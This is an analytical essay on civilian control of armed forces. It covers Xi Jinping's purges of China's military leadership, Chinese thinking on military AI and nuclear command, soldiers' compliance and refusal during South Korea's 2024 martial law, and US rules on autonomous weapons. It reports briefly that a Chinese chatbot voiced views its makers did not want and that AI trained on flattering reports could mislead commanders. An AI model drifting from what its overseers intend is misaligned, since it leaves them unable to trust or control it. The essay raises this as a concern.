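China's constitution gives the commission's chairman overall responsibility for its work, which is known as the chairman responsibility system. But for decades the army's general departments and service headquarters still held much of the power to command and manage the forces, according to the Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News* (2026). Under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, two generals who served as vice-chairmen ran the army from day to day and sold promotions. A military court later jailed one of them, Guo Boxiong, for life, and the other, Xu Caihou, died before his trial.

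Xi set out to put the system into practice. In early 2016 he replaced the four general departments with fifteen smaller offices that report to the commission. In 2017 the party wrote the system into its charter. The People's Armed Police, the main force for suppressing unrest, had answered to both the commission and the civilian cabinet, but from January 2018 it answered only to the commission.

Xi is the only civilian on the commission. He became a civilian vice-chairman in 2010, as Hu's expected successor, but no civilian has held that post since 2012. No independent legislature, court or civilian ministry reviews the commission's decisions. Civilian control of the Chinese military therefore depends to an unusual degree on one man, whose oversight depends on what officers report to him.

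How closely Xi directs the army is less certain. Many scholars assume an unspoken bargain in which the party leaves military matters to the officers in return for their political loyalty. Saunders (2026) notes in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* that Xi claimed the right to make every military decision but in practice continued to respect many of the army's institutional interests.

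### Weeks's eight questions

In the 1980s, senior figures in China's ruling party were powerful enough to force out three successive party leaders, Hua Guofeng, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang. Deng played a decisive part in all three removals, so they also show how much depended on him. No party leader has been forced out this way since.

The best-known sign of change came on 11 March 2018, when the National People's Congress, China's legislature, voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish presidential term limits. The presidency is the least powerful of Xi's three main posts, and Esarey and Han point out in *The Xi Jinping Effect* that the party leadership never had term limits. The commission chairmanship had none either. But Jiang Zemin had handed over the party leadership after thirteen years and Hu after ten, and the vote showed officials that they could not count on Xi doing the same.

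None of the eight questions on Weeks's personalism scale is about term limits. Her main data end in 1999, so the answers below are judgements based on the public record.

| Weeks's question | 2012, under Hu | October 2026, under Xi |
|---|---|---|
| Does high office depend on the leader's personal favour? | No | Yes |
| Does the leader personally control the security forces? | No | Yes |
| Does the leader choose most members of the Politburo or its equivalent? | No | Yes |
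| Do specialists see the Politburo as a rubber stamp? | No | Probably |
| Has the leader badly disrupted the military hierarchy, or created forces loyal to him personally? | No | Probably, by disruption |
| Has the regime killed, jailed or exiled dissenting officers, or officers from rival regional or ethnic groups? | No | Disputed |
| Are officers shut out of most decisions? | No | Disputed |
| Is the successor or heir apparent from the leader's family, clan or ethnic minority? | No | No, there is no heir |

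Three of the answers had already largely changed by 2018. That year, in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman*, Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright found that high office depended on loyalty to Xi and that he largely controlled appointments to the party's top committee and the security apparatus. But they concluded that he had not yet become a personalist dictator, because he had risen through a strong party, competence still counted in promotions, and he had no armed force loyal to him alone, as Vladimir Putin has in Russia's National Guard.

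At the party congress of October 2022, Xi filled the Politburo's seven-man Standing Committee with allies, and the most prominent officials from outside his circle lost their places. The Politburo meets in secret, so outsiders cannot count how often members disagree with him. Specialists rely on indirect evidence, such as the requirement that party members uphold Xi as the party's "core". *Balances, Norms and Institutions* (2021) concludes that Chinese politics had not been so personalized since Mao. V-Dem scores how far governments portray their leaders as extraordinary, and Jadeja (2022) reported in *China's 'Historical Resolution' celebrating Xi Jinping* that Xi's score had approached Mao's by 2017. A personality cult is weaker evidence of Xi's control over his colleagues than a record of him overruling them would be.

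The military hierarchy has changed most since 2023. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (August 2026) found that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many senior posts. Either a disrupted hierarchy or a personal army is enough for a yes to Weeks's question. Wright's newer measure of personalism, set out in *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, separates military purges from the creation of a paramilitary group. On that measure, China would get a yes for the purges but still a no for a personal paramilitary force.

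Counting only the three clear answers would give China a score of 0.375, below Weeks's cutoff of 0.5, and China would remain a machine. Adding the two probable answers raises the score to 0.625, and adding the two disputed ones as well raises it to 0.875. The case for reclassifying China as personalist is strong, though it depends on judgements about closed meetings. If China were reclassified, Xi would be a boss because he is a civilian, and bosses were the dictators who started the most disputes in Kim's tests.

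### The removals, 2023 to 2026

The purge began with the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. The purge later removed several dozen generals and admirals, according to the China Leadership Monitor. The authorities announced the most important steps as follows.

| Date | Announcement |
|---|---|
| 31 July 2023 | Xi promotes a new commander and a new commissar for the Rocket Force, both from outside it |
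| 24 October 2023 | The legislature's standing committee removes General Li Shangfu as defence minister and from the commission |
| 27 June 2024 | The Politburo expels Li and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe, from the party |
| 28 November 2024 | The defence ministry says Admiral Miao Hua is under investigation |
| 17 October 2025 | The defence ministry announces the expulsion of nine officers, including Miao and General He Weidong, a vice-chairman |
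| 24 January 2026 | The defence ministry says General Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and General Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff, are under investigation |
| 28 August 2026 | The legislature's standing committee removes Zhang and Liu from the state commission |
| 21 September 2026 | The Politburo expels both from the party |
| 29 October 2026 | The party's Central Committee confirms the expulsions |

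AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that the removal in August left the Central Military Commission with two active members, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, whose job had been to investigate other officers. In October the Central Committee promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, which had lost all its military members. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin* cites the analyst Neil Thomas as saying that this was the first such promotion outside a party congress since 1994.

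Zhang Youxia's fall surprised specialists more than the others did. His father had fought alongside Xi's, he was one of the few Chinese commanders with combat experience, and he had seemed to be Xi's closest ally in the army. Investigators found that he and Liu had formed cliques, been disloyal to the party and taken huge bribes for promotions, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). Neither man has had a chance to respond publicly.

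The army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, had described the case in more political terms. In January its editorial accused Zhang and Liu of "seriously trampling on and undermining" the chairman responsibility system, in the translation by China Daily (2026). He Weidong had faced a milder version of the same charge. Another *PLA Daily* editorial, on 23 September 2026, called the punishment of Zhang and Liu the removal of a major hidden political danger.

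Observers disagree about the reasons behind these phrases. Jamestown Foundation's *More Information Links Zhang Youxia's Purge to 2027 Preparations* uses later articles in the *PLA Daily* to argue that Zhang had disagreed with Xi over how to develop the forces. If he had, the answer to Weeks's question about dissenting officers is close to yes, and would be yes if a court jailed him. If he only took bribes, the answer is no. The articles are weak evidence because the *PLA Daily* is the army's own newspaper, and its editors had to justify a decision that Xi had already made.

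Loyal service to Xi did not protect people either. The Chinese text of the plenum's communiqué (2026) names 16 officers on whom the Central Committee approved reports from the military commission. They include Zhong Shaojun, who had worked for Xi since Xi was a provincial party chief and later ran the commission's general office. The punished civilians include Yuan Jie and Yu Jianfeng, who had headed state companies that build missiles and run the nuclear industry.

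### Control of the army and restraint of the leader

China has some of the firmest civilian control in the world, if the measure is whether officers obey. Xi dismissed the army's most senior general in what Taylor Fravel of MIT described to NPR as an unprecedented "decapitation" of its leadership, and the army accepted it. By contrast, Japanese officers who started a war without orders in the 1930s were promoted, and Pakistan's army overthrew the prime minister in 1999 after he tried to dismiss its chief.

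The official charges don't fit easily with this picture. If the senior vice-chairman really had been undermining Xi's authority as chairman, Xi's control had been weaker than it looked, possibly for years. If he had not, the charge was a pretext, and Xi could purge a powerful general without a good reason.

Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, gives the fullest argument that the purges have also freed Xi from restraint. In China, any attempt to remove the leader would probably come from civilians in a party meeting, but it would need senior officers to support it or at least stand aside. In the Soviet Union in 1953, after Stalin's death, Khrushchev likewise needed Marshal Zhukov's help to depose Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief (The Strategy Bridge, *Fewer Checks, More Balancing*). Dismissed officers lose their troops and their place at meetings, and their former colleagues avoid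 them. Across countries, Sudduth reports, a military purge within the past three years reduces the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove the leader by nearly 13 percent.

Sudduth adds that leaders tend to purge top commanders only when the army is too disorganized to mount a coup. The lack of resistance in 2026 may therefore reflect Xi's existing strength as much as any principled acceptance of party rule.

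The party's answer to the problem of restraint is that it supervises itself. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) credits the party's survival to popular oversight of government and to the party's own "self-reform". But the same plenum shows how hard it would be for the party to discipline its leader. Only 162 of the Central Committee's nominal 205 full members attended, and they confirmed the expulsions already decided by the Politburo, which Xi also chairs.

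The two interpretations are compatible because one concerns the army and the other concerns Xi. China has civilian control without constitutional control, as it had under Mao. The informal check on the leader that made post-Mao China a "machine" regime has probably disappeared since 2012, though nobody can be sure until insiders try to remove Xi or he loses a war.

Weeks's theory would then predict a greater readiness to use force, but the purges may make an attack less likely for some years. They removed experienced commanders, and Sudduth argues that leaders who expect a major war soon usually keep such commanders. The purges also gave the remaining officers a reason to report only good news, so after those years the officers around Xi may be even less willing to tell him that a plan will fail.

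### AI in Chinese military writing

Chinese strategists describe modern war as moving from a mechanized stage to an "informatized" one based on computer networks, and then to an "intelligentized" one in which AI shapes decisions and controls many of the weapons. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized war as "on the horizon". In his report to the 2022 party congress, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities, and the editorial on Zhang and Liu urged the army to build and use forces in new domains.

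Part of the attraction is that the party doubts its officers' judgement. Since 2015 Chinese military media have complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot

- judge a situation
- understand their superiors' intentions
- make operational decisions
- deploy troops
- deal with surprises.

Dennis Blasko, a former American army attaché in Beijing, has collected many such complaints. They are partly meant to spur officers on, so they do not measure competence. But few Chinese officers have fought a war, because China's last large one was with Vietnam in 1979. Software that recommends a plan may therefore look like a substitute for experience.

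Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes how a Go match encouraged this hope. After the program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Chinese officers took the victory as evidence that a machine could outthink a commander. The next year, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences beat human teams seven games to one in a Chinese wargaming contest. Chen Hanghui, a researcher at an army command college, wrote of a coming "singularity" on the battlefield, when human thinking could no longer keep up with machines.

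If software proposes a strike that must begin within seconds, the party committee has no time to meet, and the commissar can only trust the software or delay the attack. The committee could still approve limits on the software in advance, but its members would then need to understand how the software behaves in situations they have not thought of.

The party also cannot be sure that a machine will be politically reliable. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent withdrew a chatbot called BabyQ after it told users that it did not love the Communist Party. The incident showed that software could learn things from its training data that neither the company nor the party wanted, although a chatbot's remark is very different from a weapon disobeying an order.

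Chinese researchers have so far kept machine commanders in the laboratory. The *South China Morning Post* reported in June 2024 that a team at the National Defence University had built a virtual commander to run simulated wars, partly because senior officers had no time to take part in so many. The team gave it full authority only inside the simulation, because the principle that the party commands the gun bars any program from commanding real troops. Writers in the *PLA Daily* have also argued that people should make decisions with advice from AI, since software cannot take responsibility for the result.

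Many Chinese specialists also doubt that the technology is ready. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles and found worries about poor data, weak testing, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. The purges could make the data worse, because officers whose colleagues are disappearing have more reason to write flattering exercise reports, and a model trained on those reports will learn their bias.

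### What is in service

China has owned weapons that choose their own targets since the 1990s, when Israel sold it the Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars without an operator approving each target. The army displayed a similar Chinese weapon, the ASN-301, at a parade in 2017. Both find targets by detecting radar signals, which is much easier than telling a soldier from a farmer, and neither needs modern AI.

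At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army displayed newer systems, including robotic ground vehicles, large underwater drones and pilotless combat aircraft. In January 2026, state television showed one soldier supervising a swarm of more than 200 drones in a test. These demonstrations show that the hardware exists, but not how the swarm would perform under jamming or what the soldier would still decide.

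Purchasing records give a better idea of the army's priorities. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 contract notices for AI-related military work from 2023 and 2024. The winners included the old state arms makers, but many were universities and young private companies. Reuters reported in October 2025 that military tenders increasingly specified models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese AI company, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out support missions by itself. It could not establish whether all the products it found had been built or issued to troops.

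Corruption is another reason to be cautious about any claim that reaches the commission. Li Shangfu ran the army's equipment department for five years before he became defence minister, and the party later expelled him for taking and paying bribes in that field. The party's accusations of corruption therefore extend to people who had to check whether new weapons worked. Xi's investigators can punish such officers afterwards, but the commission has no civilian technical staff who could test the software independently.

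### Human control and nuclear weapons

China says people must remain in control of weapons, but it defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons, its diplomats listed five features of such weapons: lethality, complete autonomy throughout the task, no means of stopping the weapon once started, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn beyond what people expect. A swarm with a working recall command lacks the third feature, so a ban on weapons with all five would leave it legal. That spring China also supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed distinguishing unacceptable weapons from acceptable ones that remain under human control.

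China's support for international declarations on military AI has varied. It endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at a conference in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed document that about 60 countries supported in Seoul the following year. At a third conference, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration, but China and the United States did not.

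China has made a clearer commitment on nuclear weapons. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The agreement includes no means of verification and does not cover AI that detects an attack or recommends a response. Those uses matter more as warning times shrink. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military estimated China's stockpile in the low 600s and described work on a posture of launching after detecting incoming missiles but before they land. If the warning were wrong, such a launch would break China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

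Chinese doctrine reserves nuclear orders for the top leadership, acting through the Central Military Commission. In October 2026 the commission had two active members, and only Xi was a civilian. A decision to use nuclear weapons could meet the Lima statement's requirement that a person make it, yet still be made within minutes of a computer's warning, with almost no experienced commander left on the commission to question it.

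## South Korea, December 2024: an elected president sends troops to parliament

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to stop the National Assembly from overruling him. He had won a free election in 2022, and the constitution made him commander-in-chief. Generals had seized power in 1961 and again in 1979–80, but since the early 1990s few people had doubted that the army answered to civilians. Unlike Xi, Yoon faced institutions that could restrain him. The Assembly voted down his declaration in under three hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later. But the Assembly was able to vote partly because many soldiers carried out his orders slowly or not at all.

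Yoon's opponents held a majority in the Assembly. Hong recounts in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that they had brought 22 impeachment motions against his appointees and rejected his budget proposals. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of all Assembly members ask him to. The Assembly has 300 seats, so 151 legislators had to get into the chamber that night and stay long enough to vote for that request.

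### The orders

Yoon gave most of his orders through the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, a retired general, and telephoned some commanders himself. Minutes after the declaration, Kim told senior commanders by video link that he would punish disobedience as insubordination. Five of the officers who took part stood trial together, and in September 2026 a Seoul court convicted them all. The table gives the court's main findings, as reported in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (Choi, 2026).

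| Officer | Post | What the court found he did | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command | Discussed the plan with Yoon and Kim beforehand, and listed 14 people to arrest | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo | Head of the Capital Defense Command | Sent troops to the Assembly and passed on an order to drag legislators out | 15 years |
| Moon Sang-ho | Head of the Defense Intelligence Command | Planned to detain election officials and take computer servers | 12 years |
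| Park An-su | Army chief of staff and martial law commander | Issued a decree banning political activity and asked the police to close off the Assembly | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun | Head of the Army Special Warfare Command | Sent special forces to the Assembly and took the leading part in trying to stop the vote | 9 years |

The servers belonged to the National Election Commission, where Yoon hoped to find evidence of voting fraud. Prosecutors counted about 1,600 soldiers and 3,100 police officers in the operation. Nearly 700 of the soldiers went to the Assembly and several hundred to sites connected with the election commission. Yoon said fewer than 300 went to the Assembly.

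### The night of 3 to 4 December

Investigators have reconstructed in particular detail the movements of Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who led a security group in the Capital Defense Command. His actions appear below with the main public events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:48 p.m. | Lee phones Cho, says something seems to be happening, and tells him to mobilize a counterterrorism team |
| About 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
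| About 10:30 p.m. | Some ten soldiers from the Intelligence Command enter the election commission's offices south of Seoul |
| 11:00 p.m. | Park's decree takes effect, banning all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| 11:10 p.m. | The first of Cho's troops leave for the Assembly |
| About 11:48 p.m. | Helicopters carrying the 707th Special Mission Group begin landing in the Assembly's grounds |
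| About 12:34 a.m. | Soldiers of the 707th break windows and climb into the main building |
| 12:43 a.m. | Lee orders Cho to drag legislators out |
| About 12:48 a.m. | The Speaker opens the session |
| About 1:02 a.m. | All 190 legislators present vote to lift martial law |
| About 1:04 a.m. | Cho tells a major arriving with more troops that they must drag out everyone inside |
| About 1:25 a.m. | Cho tells him to wait nearby and not enter |
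| About 4:30 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law, and the cabinet approves |

Troops began leaving the Assembly soon after the vote, but Yoon took more than three hours to lift martial law, which the constitution required him to do once the Assembly demanded it. Prosecutors allege that he told Lee to carry on, saying he could declare martial law a second or third time. Yoon denies trying to stop the vote.

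### Who complied, who delayed and who refused

The senior commanders mostly complied. CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law* reports that, according to the indictment, Yoon told Lee that troops could shoot if necessary to get into the Assembly. He also told Kwak to get inside quickly because the legislators did not yet have a quorum. Kim Yong-hyun testified instead that the order was to bring out *yowon* (personnel, meaning soldiers), which sounds much like *uiwon* (legislators), but the Constitutional Court believed Kwak.

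Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, who commanded the 707th at the Assembly, also complied. In The Asia Business Daily's *'On-site Command' 707 Special Mission Unit Leader "Ordered to Block Parliament"*, he describes being ordered to blockade the building and told that "the number must not exceed 150". That is one vote short of the majority needed to lift martial law, though an officer with no interest in constitutional law might not have seen why the number mattered.

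An airspace rule probably caused the most useful delay. Helicopters need the Capital Defense Command's clearance to fly over central Seoul, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang, its head of operations, testified that he withheld clearance from the 707th's helicopters because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. They waited about 40 minutes, until army headquarters approved the flight. Without the wait, they could have landed shortly after 11 p.m., when far fewer legislators had arrived.

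Outright refusals were rarer. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, a battalion commander in the 1st Airborne Brigade, testified that his superior ordered him to bring legislators out and that he did not pass the order to his men. At the Counterintelligence Command, legal officers objected to taking the election commission's servers without a warrant. Teams already on the road stopped short of the buildings, and some members waited in a convenience store.

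Cho became the best-known of the officers who held back because he told reinforcements not to cross the Sogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly. He told the Constitutional Court that he had found the mission's purpose unclear and had asked Lee to reconsider. The defence ministry gave him a medal in September 2025. The first special counsel to investigate the episode, Cho Eun-suk, decided not to charge him, concluding that he had at first responded passively to Lee and then refused.

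A second special counsel, Kwon Chang-young, charged Cho in August 2026 with playing a key role in an insurrection. The case depends heavily on timing. The *Kyunghyang Shinmun* (2026) reports that Kwon's team focused on what Cho said at about 1:04 a.m. and believes he changed his mind only because the vote had passed. Investigators also have a recording of him telling a caller, probably Lee, that he will continue the operation, according to the *Segye Ilbo* (2026). Cho's side says he first thought the deployment was a surprise counterterrorism exercise, and that he held troops at the bridge to avoid the mission.

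If the times are right, Cho gave the order to wait after the vote was over, so it cannot have saved the vote. It could still have prevented a violent clash, since Yoon had not yet given up and crowds surrounded the building. Cho may have been confused, obedient and reluctant within the same two hours. The courts have not yet decided which of these explains his orders.

### Why the vote went ahead

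The court that sentenced Lee counted in his favor that he told his troops to go unarmed and that no direct force was used on the ground. But it attributed the lack of force to field commanders and soldiers who carried out their tasks passively, and to citizens who resisted. The Constitutional Court had reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Neither court tried to say how much each contributed, which would be difficult.

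The legislators' speed may have mattered as much as anything the soldiers did. Police briefly let some members through the gates before closing them again, and others climbed the fence, including the 67-year-old Speaker, Woo Won-shik. Inside, staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers. Thousands of people gathered outside and blocked military vehicles. The resolution passed with 39 votes to spare, so to block it, soldiers would have had to remove or keep out 40 of the members who voted.

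The operation was also badly planned. The 707th entered the building less than half an hour before the vote, and some of Lee's reinforcements were still at the bridge when it ended. Many of the soldiers had learned of martial law only that evening, and their commanders had not told them what to do about legislators who would not move. Some of this confusion came from the need for secrecy, because troops briefed early enough to prepare could also have warned somebody.

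The top commanders showed limited restraint, and it is hard to interpret. Park barred the special forces from using tasers and blank rounds, which the court counted in his favour, but he had also issued the decree that banned the Assembly from meeting. Kwak confessed early and testified against Yoon, which helped the courts and reduced his sentence but came too late to help the legislators that night.

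### Obeying the president and obeying the constitution

Fuller obedience to the elected civilian commander would have made the outcome worse. If every unit had moved as fast as it could and dragged out whoever it found, the Assembly would probably have failed to reach 151 votes, and people might have died. By Feaver's standard, the officers who withheld clearances or delayed orders were shirking, and the army would have done best by helping the president shut down the legislature.

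Constitutional control explains this case better. South Korea's constitution gives the president command of the forces "under the conditions prescribed by" the constitution and law, and separately requires the forces to stay politically neutral. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon, it held that he had violated "the political neutrality of the armed forces and the duty of supreme command", according to the translation in The News International's *South Korea court upholds President Yoon's impeachment, strips him of office*. On this view, the president had no authority to order officers to drag out legislators, so an officer who refused was not defying civilian authority.

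No court had yet ruled at 11:30 p.m. on 3 December, so an officer who refused orders then had to interpret the constitution on his own, against the commander-in-chief and with only minutes to think. After 1:02 a.m. he had a resolution from the Assembly to rely on. This is an argument for judging early and late refusals differently. It also explains why the vote was so valuable to soldiers who wanted a reason to stop.

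Yoon says in his defence that declaring martial law is a lawful presidential power and that he meant only to warn the opposition. The Constitutional Court held that martial law cannot be used as a warning because it requires an actual crisis that the police cannot handle. The troops' tasks also fit Yoon's explanation poorly, because they included counting legislators, which a warning would not require.

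A stronger worry is that officers who may disobey to protect the constitution will sometimes be wrong about what it requires, or will pretend it requires what they want. Japanese officers in the 1930s claimed to be defending the emperor's authority, and South Korean coup leaders said they were saving the nation. Holding back, as the soldiers of 2024 did, can also end a government. The Japanese army brought down Yonai's cabinet by refusing to supply an army minister. The two refusals differ because Yoon wanted soldiers to stop a vote that the constitution protected, whereas Yonai wanted a minister so that he could govern lawfully.

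The episode is a single event in a country where people still remember military rule, including the army's killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980. It cannot show how often soldiers elsewhere would hesitate, or whether the vote would have passed if these soldiers had not. No AI took part, so the argument that automated forces would remove this check is an inference from that night's events.

### The trials

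In February 2026 a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It found that he had sent troops to the Assembly to paralyse it and to arrest leading politicians. He appealed, and prosecutors again asked for the death penalty. The appeals court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). Kim Yong-hyun, who received 30 years, will hear the outcome of his appeal the same day.

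Yoon is already serving a final seven-year sentence for related offences, including using his security service to resist arrest. He is also appealing a 30-year sentence over drones that the military flew to Pyongyang in October 2024, according to UA.News' *Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*, which cites the *Korea Herald*. Prosecutors said he wanted to create a pretext for martial law by provoking North Korea. If they are right, the case fits poorly with the theory that voters restrain democratic leaders from using force abroad. The government would not confirm the flights at the time, so voters had little basis for judging him.

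Prosecutors had charged 75 people in 43 cases by early December 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*. Outcomes for officers below the five senior commanders have varied. A court sentenced Kim Hyun-tae, former commander of the 707th Special Mission Group, to 12 years in prison and his counterpart in the 1st Airborne Brigade to 10, according to Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years* (2026). The same court acquitted two other officers because it doubted that they shared the aim of disabling the Assembly or the election commission.

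Intent became still more important on 19 November 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in the case of former prime minister Han Duck-soo. The court left "no doubt" that the martial law declaration was unconstitutional, but held that a defendant is guilty of insurrection only if he foresaw that the constitutional order might be undermined and was at least willing to accept that. Under this test, an officer might be innocent if he thought he was on an exercise, but not if he understood the order and carried it out.

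Prosecutors have also charged Kim Myung-soo, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's highest-ranking officer, for doing too little. He allegedly took no action even though aides told him several times that the declaration was flawed and that he should pull the troops back, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel indicts ex-JCS chief over martial law involvement* (2026). His side says the defence minister had taken over the troops and sidelined him. A private at the Assembly door protected the legislators by not acting, but if Kim had the authority to recall the troops, his inaction left the legislators in danger.

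### Changing the law on orders

South Korean soldiers already had some legal basis for refusing orders, because the military criminal code punishes disobedience only when the order is "legitimate". But a soldier that night could not know whether his orders would later be judged legitimate. If he disobeyed and they were, he faced one to seven years in prison, the penalty in an area under martial law. If he obeyed and the attempt failed, he might face an insurrection charge, which carries at least five years for anyone with a key role.

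A rough calculation shows the position this put officers in. Suppose refusing costs an officer 4 years if martial law succeeds, and obeying costs him 10 if it fails. He does better by refusing when

*chance of failure × 10 > chance of success × 4*

which is true whenever he puts the chance of failure above about 29%. Heavier sentences for obeying lower that threshold, and the convictions of 2026 have presumably lowered it for any future attempt. But the calculation depends on which side the officer expects to win. It gives him no reason to refuse an unlawful order that looks certain to succeed.

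In July 2025 the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to forbid anyone from obstructing legislators entering the Assembly, and to bar soldiers and police from entering without the Speaker's approval. An officer now has to ask only whether the Speaker has agreed, which is much simpler than judging whether an emergency exists. The same month, Ahn Gyu-back became the first defence minister in 64 years who had not been a career military officer.

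Legislators also proposed adding an explicit right to refuse unlawful orders to the law on military service. It is hard to decide how obvious the illegality must be. If soldiers could refuse only plainly unlawful orders, most of them would still have had to board the helicopters, because an order to fly to the Assembly does not specify what they will have to do there. A broader right would have let them refuse the flight, but it would also let soldiers refuse a lawful deployment because they suspect it will lead to something unlawful.

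The charge against Cho may affect future officers as much as any new law. An official from the first special counsel's team told the *Seoul Shinmun* (2026) that prosecuting soldiers for failing to refuse orders meant judging them with hindsight, and that the team had to consider how an army functions. Some lawyers fear that witnesses who helped convict the generals will now stop talking. If a court convicts Cho, an officer who has already sent out his troops will have less to gain by calling them back.

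## United States: civilian oversight of a military that uses AI

American officers have never tried to overthrow their government, and in 2026 they were carrying out a civilian secretary's order to adopt AI as fast as possible. Civilian oversight of how the military uses AI is weaker than officers' obedience to civilian leaders. The Pentagon used AI tools in that year's war with Iran while several offices responsible for catching errors were short of staff or had stopped meeting. Civilian leaders had themselves proposed many of the cuts to these offices.

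### Who can see and correct

The president commands the armed forces, and his orders pass through the secretary of defence to the combatant commands, which run operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. By law the secretary must be a civilian. A recently retired career officer needs an exemption from Congress, which James Mattis got in 2017 and Lloyd Austin in 2021. The present secretary, Pete Hegseth, is a former National Guard officer and television presenter. Since September 2025 his department has also used the name Department of War.

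Congress sets the military's budget, and the Constitution forbids it to fund the army for more than two years at a time. It can also require the Pentagon by law to set up an office or report on a programme. The Senate confirms the defence secretary, senior civilian officials, generals and admirals, but it is hard to use this power to change a particular policy. In 2023 one senator, Tommy Tuberville, held up more than 400 military promotions for months in protest against the Pentagon's policy on travel for abortions, and the policy stayed in place.

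Congress learns much of what it knows about the Pentagon's failings from the department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The inspector general works inside the Pentagon but reports to both the secretary and Congress, while GAO works for Congress. Both can examine records and interview officials, but they can only recommend changes. Secrecy also limits what Congress can learn. In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects left out the classified ones.

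An inspector general is also easier to remove in practice than under the law. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

### The rule on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or require a person to approve each target, so a commander can exercise that judgment in advance, when setting the weapon's limits.

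The directive's requirements are meant to make that earlier decision meaningful. A weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Operators need a display they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The wording is vague because the time available for judgement varies between weapons. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles arriving within seconds leaves less time than a drone hunting vehicles near a town. Campaigners want the stricter standard of meaningful human control.

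Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice:

| Stage | Civilians who must approve | Officer who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering | Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Before the forces receive it | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment | Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |

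A weapon whose algorithms, missions or targets change substantially has to go through both reviews again. Some weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report approvals and waivers to the congressional defence committees.

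The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, or systems that are not weapons. On its face, the last exclusion covers decision-support systems, so they can influence thousands of attacks without the senior review.

Outsiders have also had little evidence of how the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not discuss individual weapons. Few weapons may have needed the review, or the Pentagon may have kept its approvals secret.

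The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review of it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the memorandum could signal a major change in policy. It reported that President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, so the update was due at the beginning of September. Press coverage of a congressional hearing that month still cited the 2023 text as the Pentagon's rule. The White House wanted the update to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This wording protects the commander's authority over AI systems but does not specify how closely a commander must supervise them.

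### From responsible AI to "AI-first"

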